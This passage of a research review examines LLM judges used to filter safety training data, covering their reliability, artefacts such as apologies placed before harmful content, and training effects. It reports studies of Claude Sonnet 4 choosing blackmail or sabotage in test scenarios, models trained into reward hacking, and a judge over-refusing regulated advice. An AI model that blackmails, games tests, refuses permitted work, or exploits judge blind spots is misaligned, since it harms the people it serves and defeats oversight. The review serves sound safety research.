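|---|---|
| Unfiltered set against D2O with nothing added | The effect of adding self-corrected answers |
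| Random subset against unfiltered set | The effect of which prompts pass the filter |
| AI-filtered set against random subset | The effect of GPT-4o's choice of answers |
| Human-filtered set against AI-filtered set | Whether people choose better than GPT-4o |

The random subset matters because filtering examples also changes the mix of prompts. Lee and colleagues' strictest filter kept mostly prompts that the model already handled well. If GPT-4o's filter had a similar effect, the change in prompts could be mistaken for a benefit or harm of GPT-4o's judgement.

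People who took no part in the filtering would rate the answers without knowing which model wrote them. A judge model from a developer other than OpenAI would also score them, since it is less likely to favour the same kinds of answers as GPT-4o. The test should include ordinary requests as well as harmful ones, and the researchers should train on each set several times and report answer lengths.

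None of this would take much computing or labour. Most of Duan and colleagues' runs on Alpaca, which is larger than Phi-3-mini, took about an hour and a half on eight graphics processors. At that pace, five runs on each of the four sets would take about 30 hours, plus the time to generate the answers. Their student raters spent roughly two and a half hours on 600 answers and received $30. One person working at the same speed could check an answer to each of the 14,016 training prompts in about 58 hours, although 15 seconds per answer is fast for judging harm.

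The number of ratings needed depends on the size of the effect. The predicted 95% preference for the filtered model over plain D2O would be easy to confirm with 200 prompts. If GPT-4o's choice of answers accounts for only a small part of that preference, and people prefer the AI-filtered model to the random-subset one 55% of the time, raters would need about 800 comparisons to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

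## How reliably language models judge the safety of a response

Duan and colleagues did not compare GPT-4o's choice of answers with people's. Other researchers have compared many judges, often including GPT-4o, with human labels. Current judges are good at recognising explicit harm, such as instructions for a crime. They are much less reliable when the harm depends on context, when a harmful answer includes an apology or a warning, or when the developer's rules differ from those the judge learned in training.

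### Explicit harm and kappa

In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) report one of the best results for a judge. They sent 370 harmful requests to five models, each in five versions, including a paraphrase and a Chinese translation. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 then answered two narrow questions about every response: whether it refused, and whether it gave harmful content that someone could use. A human annotator labelled 185 of the responses without seeing the judge's verdicts. Cohen's kappa between the annotator and the judge was 0.86 for usable harmful content and 0.91 for refusal.

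Kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*_o is the share of responses on which the raters agree. *p*_e is the share on which they would agree if each kept the same number of "safe" and "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Kappa corrects for chance agreement, which matters because most responses in a typical safety test are safe. Zhou and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge 250 of the responses, and it agreed with Claude on 95.2% of them. One judge called 21 responses unsafe and the other 19. Two raters who assigned the same numbers of labels at random would still agree on 85.3% of responses, because both would call most of them safe. Kappa is therefore (0.952 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.67.

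These counts imply that both judges flagged the same 14 responses and that only one judge flagged each of another 12, so they agreed on just over half of the responses that either flagged. A judge that called every response safe would have matched the stricter judge 91.6% of the time, with a kappa of 0.

Kappa also depends on what share of the responses are unsafe. Suppose a judge catches 90% of unsafe responses and correctly passes 95% of safe ones. Compared with a perfect rater, its kappa is 0.85 when half of the responses are unsafe, but 0.70 when only 8% are. Zhou and colleagues deliberately included extra unsafe responses among the 185, so the kappa of 0.86 would probably be lower on a random sample. That figure is also based on one person's labels.

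GPT-4o has done well on explicit harm too. Biskupski and Kleber (2026), in *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, tested 37 models on 534 labelled items, mostly answers involving dangerous behaviour, crime, personal data and similar problems. GPT-4o scored best, with an F1 of 0.96 out of 1. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are bad with the share of bad items that the judge flags. One person again supplied the labels, and about half of the items were bad, which makes a high F1 easier to reach than if bad items were rare.

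### Harm that depends on context

Judges agree much less about advice in regulated fields such as finance. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) gave six judges GPT-4o mini's responses to two sets of requests. The first set had 300 requests for regulated advice or automated decisions, such as estimating a credit score. The second had 56 requests involving violence, crime and other overt harm. The judges answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

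This table gives the English results. Alpha is Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does but also works with more than two raters.

| Question | Regulated advice: raw agreement | Regulated advice: alpha | Overt harm: raw agreement | Overt harm: alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is the response safe? | 74% | −0.04 | 92% | 0.60 |
| Does it refuse? | 99.8% | 0.40 | 95% | 0.90 |
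| Is it helpful? | 90% | 0.19 | 90% | 0.78 |
| Does it give warnings? | 82% | 0.13 | 81% | 0.52 |
| Does it explain itself? | 77% | 0.54 | 77% | 0.52 |
| Is it culturally sensitive? | 85% | 0.19 | 54% | 0.03 |

The judges agreed on helpfulness 90% of the time in both sets, but alpha was 0.19 for the regulated advice and 0.78 for the other set. Nearly all the judges called nearly all of the regulated advice helpful, so their agreement there means little. They agreed on whether that advice was safe no more often than expected by chance.

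Much of the disagreement came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice. Only a refusal meets that standard, so a filter that used it would select refusals even where a careful answer would have been more useful. GPT-4o mini, which had written the responses, went to the opposite extreme. It gave every piece of regulated advice the same safety verdict in all six languages tested, so its verdicts were perfectly consistent but gave no information about which responses were safe.

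Vishnubhotla and colleagues had no human labels, so they couldn't tell from their figures which judges were right. But when they read some of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts, they found that it was better at detecting what a response contained than what it left out. In one case, it called an answer safe in English but called the Hindi translation unsafe because it lacked warnings, which the English version also lacked.

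Conversations with AI companions are hard to judge for a different reason. Role-play can look like abuse, and manipulation can look like affection. *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026) tested 20 models on 2,123 conversations with the companion app Replika that users had posted on Reddit. Each model had to classify each conversation as harmless or as one of eight kinds of harm. GPT-4o was the most accurate, at 86%, followed by the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 83%. The small Llama-3-8B scored 26%.

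Manipulation was the hardest category. Even the best model was right about only 75% of the conversations it labelled as manipulation, compared with 98% for sexual behaviour. Many models also flagged harmless conversations. Of 465 such conversations, GPT-5.4 flagged 26%, GPT-4o 25%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 9% and Mistral Medium 3 90%. In one of these conversations, the user and Replika were acting out an abduction scene, and some models classed it as physical aggression.

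The false alarm rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because Ren and colleagues chose conversations that at least four of six smaller models had flagged, so even the harmless ones tended to look suspicious. The rates they report for those six models are too low to be consistent with this rule, so the exact figures may not be reliable. The accuracy figures may be too high, because the annotator revised the labels while looking at the models' answers. The annotator's first labels had agreed only moderately with the models' most common answer (kappa = 0.59).

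### Other languages, and warnings before harm

In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government AI safety institutes and partner bodies from several countries, including Singapore, Japan, Kenya and the UK, tested a language model judge in ten languages. Its verdicts on two open models' responses differed from those of human annotators 18.9% of the time in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, including English, the rate was 5% or less.

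These raw rates make the judge look more reliable than it is, because the annotators accepted most responses. Averaged across languages, they accepted 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. A judge that accepted everything would have disagreed with them about a fifth of the time, only slightly more often than the real judge did in Japanese.

The most common cause of disagreement between the judge and the human annotators was a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. In one example, a user asked whether a lock of hair they had from a named man would work for a DNA test. The model explained what condition the hair had to be in, mentioned legal and ethical considerations, and suggested consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted the response as factual and noted the warning. The human annotator rejected it because the detail and tone seemed to encourage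 testing someone without their consent. Annotators who worked on Cantonese also noticed that the judge accepted responses that encouraged a harmful idea as long as they gave no detailed steps.

A judge can remain reliable in languages other than English. Zhou and colleagues report a kappa for usable harmful content of 0.92 in English, 0.82 in Chinese and 0.81 in a mixture of the two. They used a strong recent model and asked it a narrow question. Vij and colleagues don't name their judge, which they chose partly for its low cost, and they asked it whether a response was acceptable overall. Either the choice of model or the breadth of the question could explain the gap between the two studies' results.

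### The effect of prompts and rating scales

A model can judge the same responses differently when developers give it different instructions. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) measured this effect in ten recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The models rated how toxic 521 sentences were and how positive or negative another 501 were. They also checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. Rating toxicity is close to judging whether a response is safe, though none of the three tasks is quite the same.

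After the researchers converted all ratings to a scale of 1 to 7, the average score from a model judge differed from the average human score by only 0.11 points. But the choice of scale alone could shift the average toxicity score by up to 0.93 points. Most of the error occurred on a scale from −3 to 3, where the judges rated sentences as too toxic. The researchers suspect that the models took zero to mean "neutral" instead of "moderately toxic". More detailed instructions reduced the error.

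The models marked 96.5% of the exam answers correctly. The wording of the prompt barely affected that figure, but it had a much larger effect on the kind of mistake they made. Wrongly accepted answers made up 81.3% of their errors with a short prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. At 96.5% accuracy, that is about 28 and 18 wrongly accepted answers per thousand, respectively. Accuracy counts false acceptances and false rejections equally, but a developer who wants to keep harmful answers out of training will care more about false acceptances.

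The choice of model mattered most. On slightly contentious answers, GPT-5.5 erred only by rejecting correct answers, while Gemini 3.7 Flash erred only by accepting wrong ones. Another Gemini model had written the answers, which may have made Gemini 3.7 Flash more lenient. On the most ambiguous answers, switching models changed 36.5% of the verdicts. For most answers, the researchers treated the verdict that nearly all the judges gave as correct, so the 96.5% may be somewhat too high.

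### Apologies and other artefacts

Models tend to apologise when they refuse, so an apology usually signals a safe answer. A judge could learn to look for apologies instead of harm. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by adding an apology to the start of responses and leaving the rest unchanged. In their example, a user requests tweets claiming that chemtrails are real. The altered response apologises, says a chatbot can't respond to the request, and then supplies the tweets.

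One study tested 11 judges on 2,303 pairs of responses covering misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. It also tested four other artefacts and measured the effect of each in two ways.

In the tie-detection test, the judge compares a response with an altered copy of that response. The two are equally safe, so the right verdict is a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons the altered copy wins minus the percentage the original wins. It runs from −100 to 100, and 0 means no overall preference.

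The win-rate test is closer to ordinary use. The judge compares responses from two models, and the researchers calculate each model's win rate. They then add the artefact to all of one model's responses and measure how much its win rate changes. They repeat this for the other model and average the two changes.

These are the results for the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. Positive numbers mean that the artefact helped or, for position, that GPT-4o favoured the first response.

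| Artefact | Tie detection | Change in win rate, points |
|---|---|---|
| Apology at the start | 83 | 13 |
| Invented source | −4 | −7 |
| Same content in more words | −14 | −1 |
| Offer of further help at the end | 0 | 0 |
| Order of the two responses | 0 | −15 |

When two responses are otherwise identical, even a slight preference for apologies could decide every comparison, so the figure of 83 doesn't mean that an apology makes GPT-4o consider most harmful responses safe. The 13-point change in win rate is more worrying, because those responses differed in other ways too and the apology still altered many verdicts. A developer comparing two models could easily mistake a gap of that size for a difference in safety.

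Judges did not favour longer responses, although reward models often do. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had a model make each response longer without adding information, whereas longer responses in ordinary use often say more. Earlier findings that judges prefer length may therefore partly reflect a preference for extra content.

A judge's agreement with people didn't predict how much an apology would affect its judgements. GPT-4o matched the majority human label on 68% of pairs. Cohere's Command R Plus matched it on only 62%, which tied for the lowest rate, yet an apology hardly affected its judgements. It scored −2 on tie detection, and its win rates moved by one point. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement of any single judge, at 71%, but scored 66 on tie detection.

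This can happen because apologies and safety tend to occur together in ordinary test data. If 80% of the safe responses in a dataset contain an apology, a judge that only checks for apologies will agree with people most of the time. It will fail on responses that apologise and then help with a harmful request, but the problem won't show up in a dataset with few of them. Vij and colleagues found such responses in several languages without deliberately adding them, so this weakness matters in practice.

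Ordinary changes of style can also mislead judges. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, had a model rewrite 100 responses, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as stories. A person who labelled the new versions gave almost exactly the same verdicts as before. The researchers then tested four open models built specifically to detect harmful content. These are the shares of harmful responses that each one missed:

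| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

Three of the four classifiers missed more harmful responses when they were written as stories. Llama Guard 3 didn't, but it flagged more of the harmless stories (18%, up from 12%). There were only 50 harmful responses, so a ten-point change is five responses, and WildGuard's result is less certain than HarmBench's. None of the four is a general-purpose model like GPT-4o, which may respond to style differently.

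### Judges that apply their own definition of safety

Developers often put their safety policy in the judge's prompt, as Wang and colleagues did for STAR-1. *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges follow such a policy or apply a standard they already have. The 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety classification. In most tests, the judges assessed whether a user's request was unsafe, but the paper reports the same pattern for responses.

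The first experiment removed the policy from the prompt. Accuracy changed by no more than about two percentage points, so the judges hadn't needed the policy. Its rules resembled those of the major AI companies, which the judges had probably learned in training.

The researchers then changed the rules for what counted as safe. Under one version, any mention of self-harm was safe and any mention of sexual content was unsafe. Under another, any mention of a sensitive topic was unsafe, even a neutral question about where to find support for self-harm. The new rules should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts on a set of 779 requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, but the judges changed about 5%.

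To check whether the judges simply couldn't follow unusual instructions, the researchers gave them an absurd rule under which only ball sports were unsafe. Most applied it perfectly to texts about sport and school subjects. But when the texts included content that would normally count as unsafe, the Claude models and a small Cohere model got between 15% and 45% of the verdicts wrong.

The word "unsafe" seems to be part of the problem. When the researchers kept the altered rules but asked the judges to sort requests into "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe", without mentioning safety, the judges followed the changes more than twice as well, though still imperfectly. So they must have understood the rules reasonably well in the original test too.

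Judges benefited more from facts they didn't already know. Alloula and colleagues wrote 194 requests containing slang or events from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to have seen in training. Explaining the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 score by 0.06, while irrelevant explanations did no harm. In the multilingual set, explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit, probably because the judges already knew most of the terms. The judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of these multilingual requests whatever explanation they received. Many of those verdicts were already right, so keeping them isn't in itself a fault.

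This rigidity does little harm if a developer's policy resembles those of the big AI companies. It is a serious problem for a developer with different rules, such as a publisher of crime fiction or a service in a country that restricts talk of alcohol. A judge may agree closely with people on a standard test and still apply another company's policy instead of the developer's.

### When the judge and the human label disagree

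All of these studies treat human labels as the standard, but human labels can be wrong. Duan and colleagues took language models' disagreement with the labels in Anthropic's HH data as evidence that the labels were poor. GPT-3.5 preferred the human-chosen response in 54% of pairs, and GPT-4 in 34.49%. If both models judged the same pairs, they disagreed with each other on at least 19.5% of them, so they can't both be a reliable check on the labels.

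Suppose there are no ties, and that the judge and the human label make their mistakes independently. If the judge is right with probability *q* and the label with probability *r*, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$\text{agreement} = qr + (1-q)(1-r)$$

GPT-3.5 agreed with the human labels 54% of the time, while choosing at random would give about 50% agreement with any set of labels. The 54% figure doesn't show whether the labels or GPT-3.5's judgements were at fault, because it could mean that the labels are right 90% of the time and the judge 55%, or the reverse. GPT-3.5 agreed with people more often than GPT-4 did, but that doesn't show that it was the better judge.

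GPT-4's 34.49% is odder because, under the same assumptions, agreement below 50% means that either the judge or the labels are wrong more often than right. Ties are a likelier explanation, since GPT-4 rated more than half of the answers from one of Duan and colleagues' models as equal to untrained Alpaca's. If it also rated many HH pairs as ties, the other 65.51% would include those ties as well as the pairs where it rated the rejected response higher. Many HH labels might then mark a difference too small to matter, which is a milder fault than marking the worse response as better.

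Model judges and human annotators may also disagree because they were given different instructions. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant told their judges to declare a tie if two responses were equally safe, but encouraged human annotators to choose the better-written one, which explains some of the disagreement in their study. The annotators also received training and a detailed set of rules that the judges did not.

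People also disagree with each other, especially about subjective matters. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's annotators reached an alpha of 0.86 on whether sentences were positive or negative, but only 0.68 on toxicity. Vij and colleagues noticed that annotators sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same item again. When people disagree this much, a model judge's disagreement with any one of them is weak evidence that the model is wrong.

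The best way to settle a disputed case is for several people to review it against written criteria, without knowing which verdict came from the judge. Duan and colleagues report no such review of the HH pairs, so we can tell from the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that at least one was unreliable on this task, but not which one.

### Remedies

Biskupski and Kleber found that judges did slightly better on average when asked to explain their reasoning before giving a verdict than when asked for the verdict first, especially if they were smaller models. GPT-4o reached its F1 score of 0.96 with a prompt that led it through the judgement step by step, but some smaller models did better with simpler prompts.

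More reasoning doesn't always make a model a better judge. Vaugrante and Hagendorff's judges were as accurate with low reasoning effort as with medium. In the Replika test, switching on a model's reasoning mode didn't consistently improve its performance. Asking a model to review its own first verdict made nearly all of Biskupski and Kleber's results worse, though GPT-4o's F1 score fell by only 0.01.

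Asking a judge to explain its answer might help most with apologies, because a judge that has to describe the whole response is less likely to rely only on the first sentence. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest trying this, but their prompt told the judges not to explain their answers. Judges allowed to reason may therefore be less sensitive than the ones they tested.

Written criteria help if they narrow the question. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant recommend asking whether a response contains a particular kind of harm instead of asking which response is safer. Zhou and colleagues' judge was asked questions like this and agreed closely with the annotator, although no study here tests narrow and broad questions on the same responses. Alloula and colleagues found that criteria are less useful for changing a judge's standards. A developer with unusual rules should test the judge on cases where those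 rules differ from common practice, and could try neutral labels such as "1" and "2".

A jury of several models is another option. If three judges each wrongly accept 10% of harmful responses, a majority vote accepts only 2.8% when their mistakes are independent, but still accepts 10% when they all make the same mistakes. Judges' mistakes about apologies are closer to the second case, since nine of Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's 11 judges favoured the apologetic copy.

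Their best jury combined Command R Plus, which largely ignored apologies, with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which had opposite preferences about response order. It was much more robust than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. It agreed with people on 70% of pairs, no better than its best member.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff had more success with current models. Averaging three judges based on different models brought the scores 35% closer to the human average on toxicity and 37% closer on sentiment. Averaging works well there because some models consistently rate too high and others too low. Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six judges disagreed about what counts as safe in regulated advice, so a majority vote there would mostly reflect which models the developer chose.

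The 2026 tests suggest that a strong current model could do most of the filtering in a setup like Duan and colleagues'. Most of their prompts ask for explicit harm, and the data is in English. The judge would need to answer separate questions about harm and usefulness, and to check for harmful content that follows a warning. A second judge from another developer could check the same answers, and a person could decide the cases where the two disagree. Zhou and colleagues' two judges disagreed on 4.8% of responses. At that rate, with one answer to each of the 14,016 training prompts, a person would need to read about 670 answers, which would take roughly three hours at the pace of Duan and colleagues' student raters. The person would also have to read a random sample of the answers that both judges accepted, because a warning that misleads one judge may well mislead the other.

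## What gets through the filter and what it does in training

The damage from a judge's mistakes depends partly on the responses it chooses from. A judge that lets through almost no flawed responses when most candidates are good can let through many when most candidates are flawed. Even a perfect judge would not remove some problems, because a safe, well-written response can still teach a model something unwanted.

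### How many flawed responses remain

Three numbers determine what share of the accepted responses are flawed:

$$\text{flawed share} = \frac{(1-g)\,f}{g\,a + (1-g)\,f}$$

- *g* is the share of candidates that are good.
- *a* is the share of good candidates that the filter accepts.
- *f* is the false-acceptance rate, the share of flawed candidates that the filter accepts.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a judge accepts 90% of good responses and 20% of flawed ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 candidates. In the last two rows, a second judge with the same error rates checks everything the first one accepted.

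| Good candidates | Judges | Good responses kept | Flawed responses kept | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | One | 720 | 40 | 5% |
| 400 | One | 360 | 120 | 25% |
| 400 | Two, with independent errors | 324 | 24 | 7% |
| 400 | Two, with identical errors | 360 | 120 | 25% |

The second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Real pairs of judges probably fall between the last two rows.

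False acceptances matter more here than false rejections. If a single judge accepted all 400 good candidates, 23% of the selected set would still be flawed. Halving the judge's false-acceptance rate to 10% instead would reduce the flawed share to 14%.

An average over the whole dataset also hides differences between prompts. If the model answers a prompt well only 5% of the time, 81% of the answers that pass this judge will be flawed. Generating more answers until one passes doesn't help, because that answer is still 81% likely to be flawed. The filter is least reliable on the prompts where the model most needs good examples. A low pass rate gives some warning, since this judge would accept 76% of the answers in the first row of the table but only about 24% on the difficult prompt. A developer could have people check the prompts with the lowest pass rates.

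Filtering out overtly harmful answers was probably fairly easy with Phi-3-mini, since few of its own answers seem to have been harmful. GPT-4o could have been a mediocre judge and still let very few harmful answers through.

### Errors that averaging leaves in place

D2O averages over all the positives for a prompt, which limits the influence of any one bad sample. To see what this can and can't fix, split the error in each accepted response into a part *s* that all of them share and a part *u* that varies at random. The average error over *K* responses is then

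$$\text{average error} = s + \frac{u_1 + \dots + u_K}{K}$$

With 11 samples, the random part typically shrinks to about 30% of its size in a single response (1/√11), while the shared part stays the same size.

One answer about acid burns might give the wrong first aid, and another might name a product that makes the burn worse. These errors differ from answer to answer, so training reinforces each one only slightly. The judge's preferences affect many answers in the same way, so the model learns them along with whatever the judge was supposed to select. If half of the candidates open with an apology, and the judge accepts 90% of those and 60% of the rest, then 60% of the accepted answers will open with an apology. Adding more samples or prompts won't change that.

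### Good behaviour that teaches little

A filter can also work as intended and still produce weak training data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes an example from Anthropic, where researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios in which it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. On average, it did so 22% of the time.

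The researchers generated many scenarios very similar to the test and collected the model's responses. A judge kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model had not taken the unethical option, but training on them reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Selecting transcripts with the preference model that Anthropic used in RLHF worked even less well. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that this model was poor at recognising good behaviour in such scenarios.

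They then added instructions to the system prompt while generating the responses. The most effective version told the model to be open about its uncertainty, oppose deception and leave final decisions to humans. They applied the same check as before and deleted the instructions before training. Training on these responses reduced misbehaviour to about 3%. The results were similar when they cut the datasets to 8,000 transcripts each, so the amount of data doesn't explain the difference.

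The model turned down the unethical option in both sets of transcripts, but it was more likely to reason about its values and obligations when given the added instructions. Without them, it often just continued with its task. A judge that checks only for misbehaviour can't tell the two sets apart, even though the set with more of this reasoning was much better to train on.

Rewriting had a similar effect in another of their datasets, where a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks for advice. Claude reviewed each answer against the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave, and rewrote it to fit better. Without this step, misbehaviour on the same tests was 19%, and Kutasov and colleagues credit the rewriting with a 19-fold reduction.

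These results apply directly to self-generated positives, because the model wrote the plain responses itself. They also match the D2O results on Alpaca, where self-generated samples were of little use until Duan and colleagues added moral instructions. In both cases, most of the benefit came from the instructions that shaped the responses. But the low figures are partly due to training on scenarios that resemble the test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in unfamiliar situations.

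Instructions used to generate training examples can also have bad effects that remain after filtering. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* is about reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task. The researchers told a model to hack coding tests, threw away every response that did so, and trained the model on the honest ones without the instruction. It then hacked more often than before. The accepted answers were honest, but half of the reasoning that led to them mentioned a test case, and 32% included a stated intention to pass the tests. A filter for reasoning models therefore has to check the reasoning as well as the answer, and even then it may be unclear what to reject, since thinking about tests is a normal part of programming.

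### Harmless examples that weaken safety

Fine-tuning a safe model on ordinary tasks can make it less safe, even when none of the examples is harmful. A small part of the data seems to cause most of the damage. *Follow the Gradient* (Reddy, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which He and colleagues (2024) picked 100 harmless examples that would push a model in the same direction as harmful ones. Training on them raised the attack success rate above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Many of the 100 were lists, bullet points or mathematics questions, which no safety judge would have reason to flag.

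Several research groups have tried to find such examples by looking at the model instead of the text. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called a representation. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, use these numbers in a method called LARF:

1. They slightly strengthen or weaken each layer in turn and count how many harmless requests the model refuses. The layer that changes the count most is the one they use.
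2. They record that layer's average representation of refusals to harmful requests, and its average representation of harmful answers to the same requests.
3. They score each training example by how much closer its representation is to the harmful answers than to the refusals:

$$\text{score} = \cos(h, h_{\text{harmful}}) - \cos(h, h_{\text{refusal}})$$

Here *h* is the example's representation, and cos is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

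Li and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples in Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions and answers. The model's attack success rate on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, rose from 3.5% to 39%. With 1,000 random examples it rose to 18.5%, and with the 1,000 lowest-scoring ones it fell to 0%.

The method is better at finding dangerous examples than at making a dataset safe by removing them. Filtering a coding dataset for Llama 3 resulted in an attack success rate of 22% on another set of harmful requests, compared with 28% for a random selection. On medical and mathematics data, the difference was less than one percentage point.

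*DataShield* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for the damage. After harmless fine-tuning, Llama 3 still represented harmful and harmless requests differently, so it could still recognise harm. But its representations of harmful requests had shifted towards those that go with complying. A dataset in which the model always does what the user asks seems to teach compliance in general, so DataShield scores each example by how far it would push the model towards complying. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, unlike the lists and mathematics that He and colleagues found. Either description would be hard to turn into a rule for a judge.

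Reddy and colleagues used gradients instead of representations, so they measured directly how each example would change the model. They scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public training dataset, and removed the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe responses from PKU-SafeRLHF. This reduced the success rate of an automated jailbreak attack by up to 22%, more than filtering with a judge did, and largely preserved the models' other abilities. The removed examples included failed attempts to use tools and arithmetic problems told as stories.

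Most of this research is about adapting a safe model to ordinary tasks, so it provides little evidence about self-generated answers to dangerous prompts. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) ran a closer test in *Multilingual Safety Signals Are Multi-Layered*, which extended LARF to many languages and several layers. One of their two datasets consisted entirely of examples already labelled safe. They trained Llama 3 either on a random fifth of it or on the fifth that their method rated least risky. On one benchmark, the model gave 2,148 harmful responses after training on the random fifth and 431 after training on the selected fifth.

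So examples labelled "safe" can still have a lot of room for improvement. However, examples score higher the more they resemble refusals, so the selected fifth may have contained more refusals. Training on more refusals would make a model safer, but possibly also more prone to over-refusal.

The compliance explanation matters most for developers who use a filter to pick *helpful* answers. If GPT-4o favoured the answers that did the most to satisfy the user, the accepted set could teach compliance even if each answer was safe. Phi-3-mini's harmfulness score shows no sign of this effect, and D2O's harmful negatives would have counteracted it.

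### Right answers carried into the wrong context

Whether an answer is appropriate depends on the question. Telling a scientist to keep research data so that others can check it is good advice, but telling an app developer to keep users' personal data may violate their privacy. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) found in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* that a model can learn the advice for the scientist and then give it to the app developer.

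They built three sets of 1,000 questions and answers with GPT-5.6 Sol. One concerned choosing farm animals by sex, another concerned keeping and sharing research data or code, and the third described dangerous acts in settings such as wildlife documentaries. A judge rejected generally less than 1% of the examples as misaligned, meaning contrary to human values, and the researchers removed those. They then fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and asked them similar questions about people:

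| Training data | Test questions | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing animals by sex | Gender equality | 0.6–3.4% | 29.2–51.1% |
| Keeping and sharing research data | Privacy | 0.2–2.4% | 11.9–31.2% |
| Dangerous acts by animals or soldiers | Physical safety | 6.3–25.8% | 17.0–31.4% |

Scores on general safety benchmarks barely moved, so a developer who ran only those would probably have missed the problem.

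Training in one context seems to affect the other because the models represent the questions in similar ways. When the researchers reduced that similarity during training, misalignment fell in most cases. They deliberately gave the test questions the same structure as the training questions, so these rates are much higher than ordinary use would produce. Rewording the questions reduced the effect but didn't remove it.

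Bakman and colleagues also looked for the problem in an existing dataset, Dolly. They found 391 examples that ask the model to choose between options, such as which vehicles to avoid if you don't want a flat tyre. After training on these examples, models were more willing to say which groups of job applicants an employer should avoid, both compared with before the training and compared with models trained on 391 random Dolly examples.

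Adding general safety data did not reliably fix the privacy problem, which remained even when the researchers added up to 4,000 answers labelled safe in PKU-SafeRLHF to the 1,000 research-data examples. Adding just 50 good answers to privacy questions brought misalignment back to its original level, but a developer has to know which context is at risk before writing them.

These experiments did not use self-generated responses. However, the proposed mechanism depends on how similar the questions look to the model, not on who wrote the answers, so self-generated positives could have the same effect. The over-refusal that followed training on STAR-1 may be a familiar example of this effect.

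A judge that sees one response at a time cannot catch this, because the response is right in its own context. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic also showed in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026) that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

### Subliminal learning

Training data can even transmit a trait unrelated to its content. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue lists of random numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything but numbers in the requested format, and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. The student then often names the owl as its favourite animal. No judge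 could find owls in the data, which contains only numbers.

The effect depends heavily on how the student is trained. Feng and colleagues trained a student on 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher. It named the cat 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which can change all of the model's weights freely, and 87% of the time after the most restricted form of LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that limits how the weights can change. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) concludes that LoRA causes the effect. Feng and colleagues disagree, because other ways of restricting the changes also strengthened it, as did adding more unique examples. The result with more examples suggests that a bigger dataset may not remove a hidden bias.

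Cloud and colleagues concluded that transfer through numbers requires teacher and student to share a base model, the model both started from before fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues, however, found weak transfer between different base models. Transfer between base models is easier when the teacher answers ordinary questions instead of listing numbers, but those answers often contain faint traces of the trait that a careful reader or judge can find.

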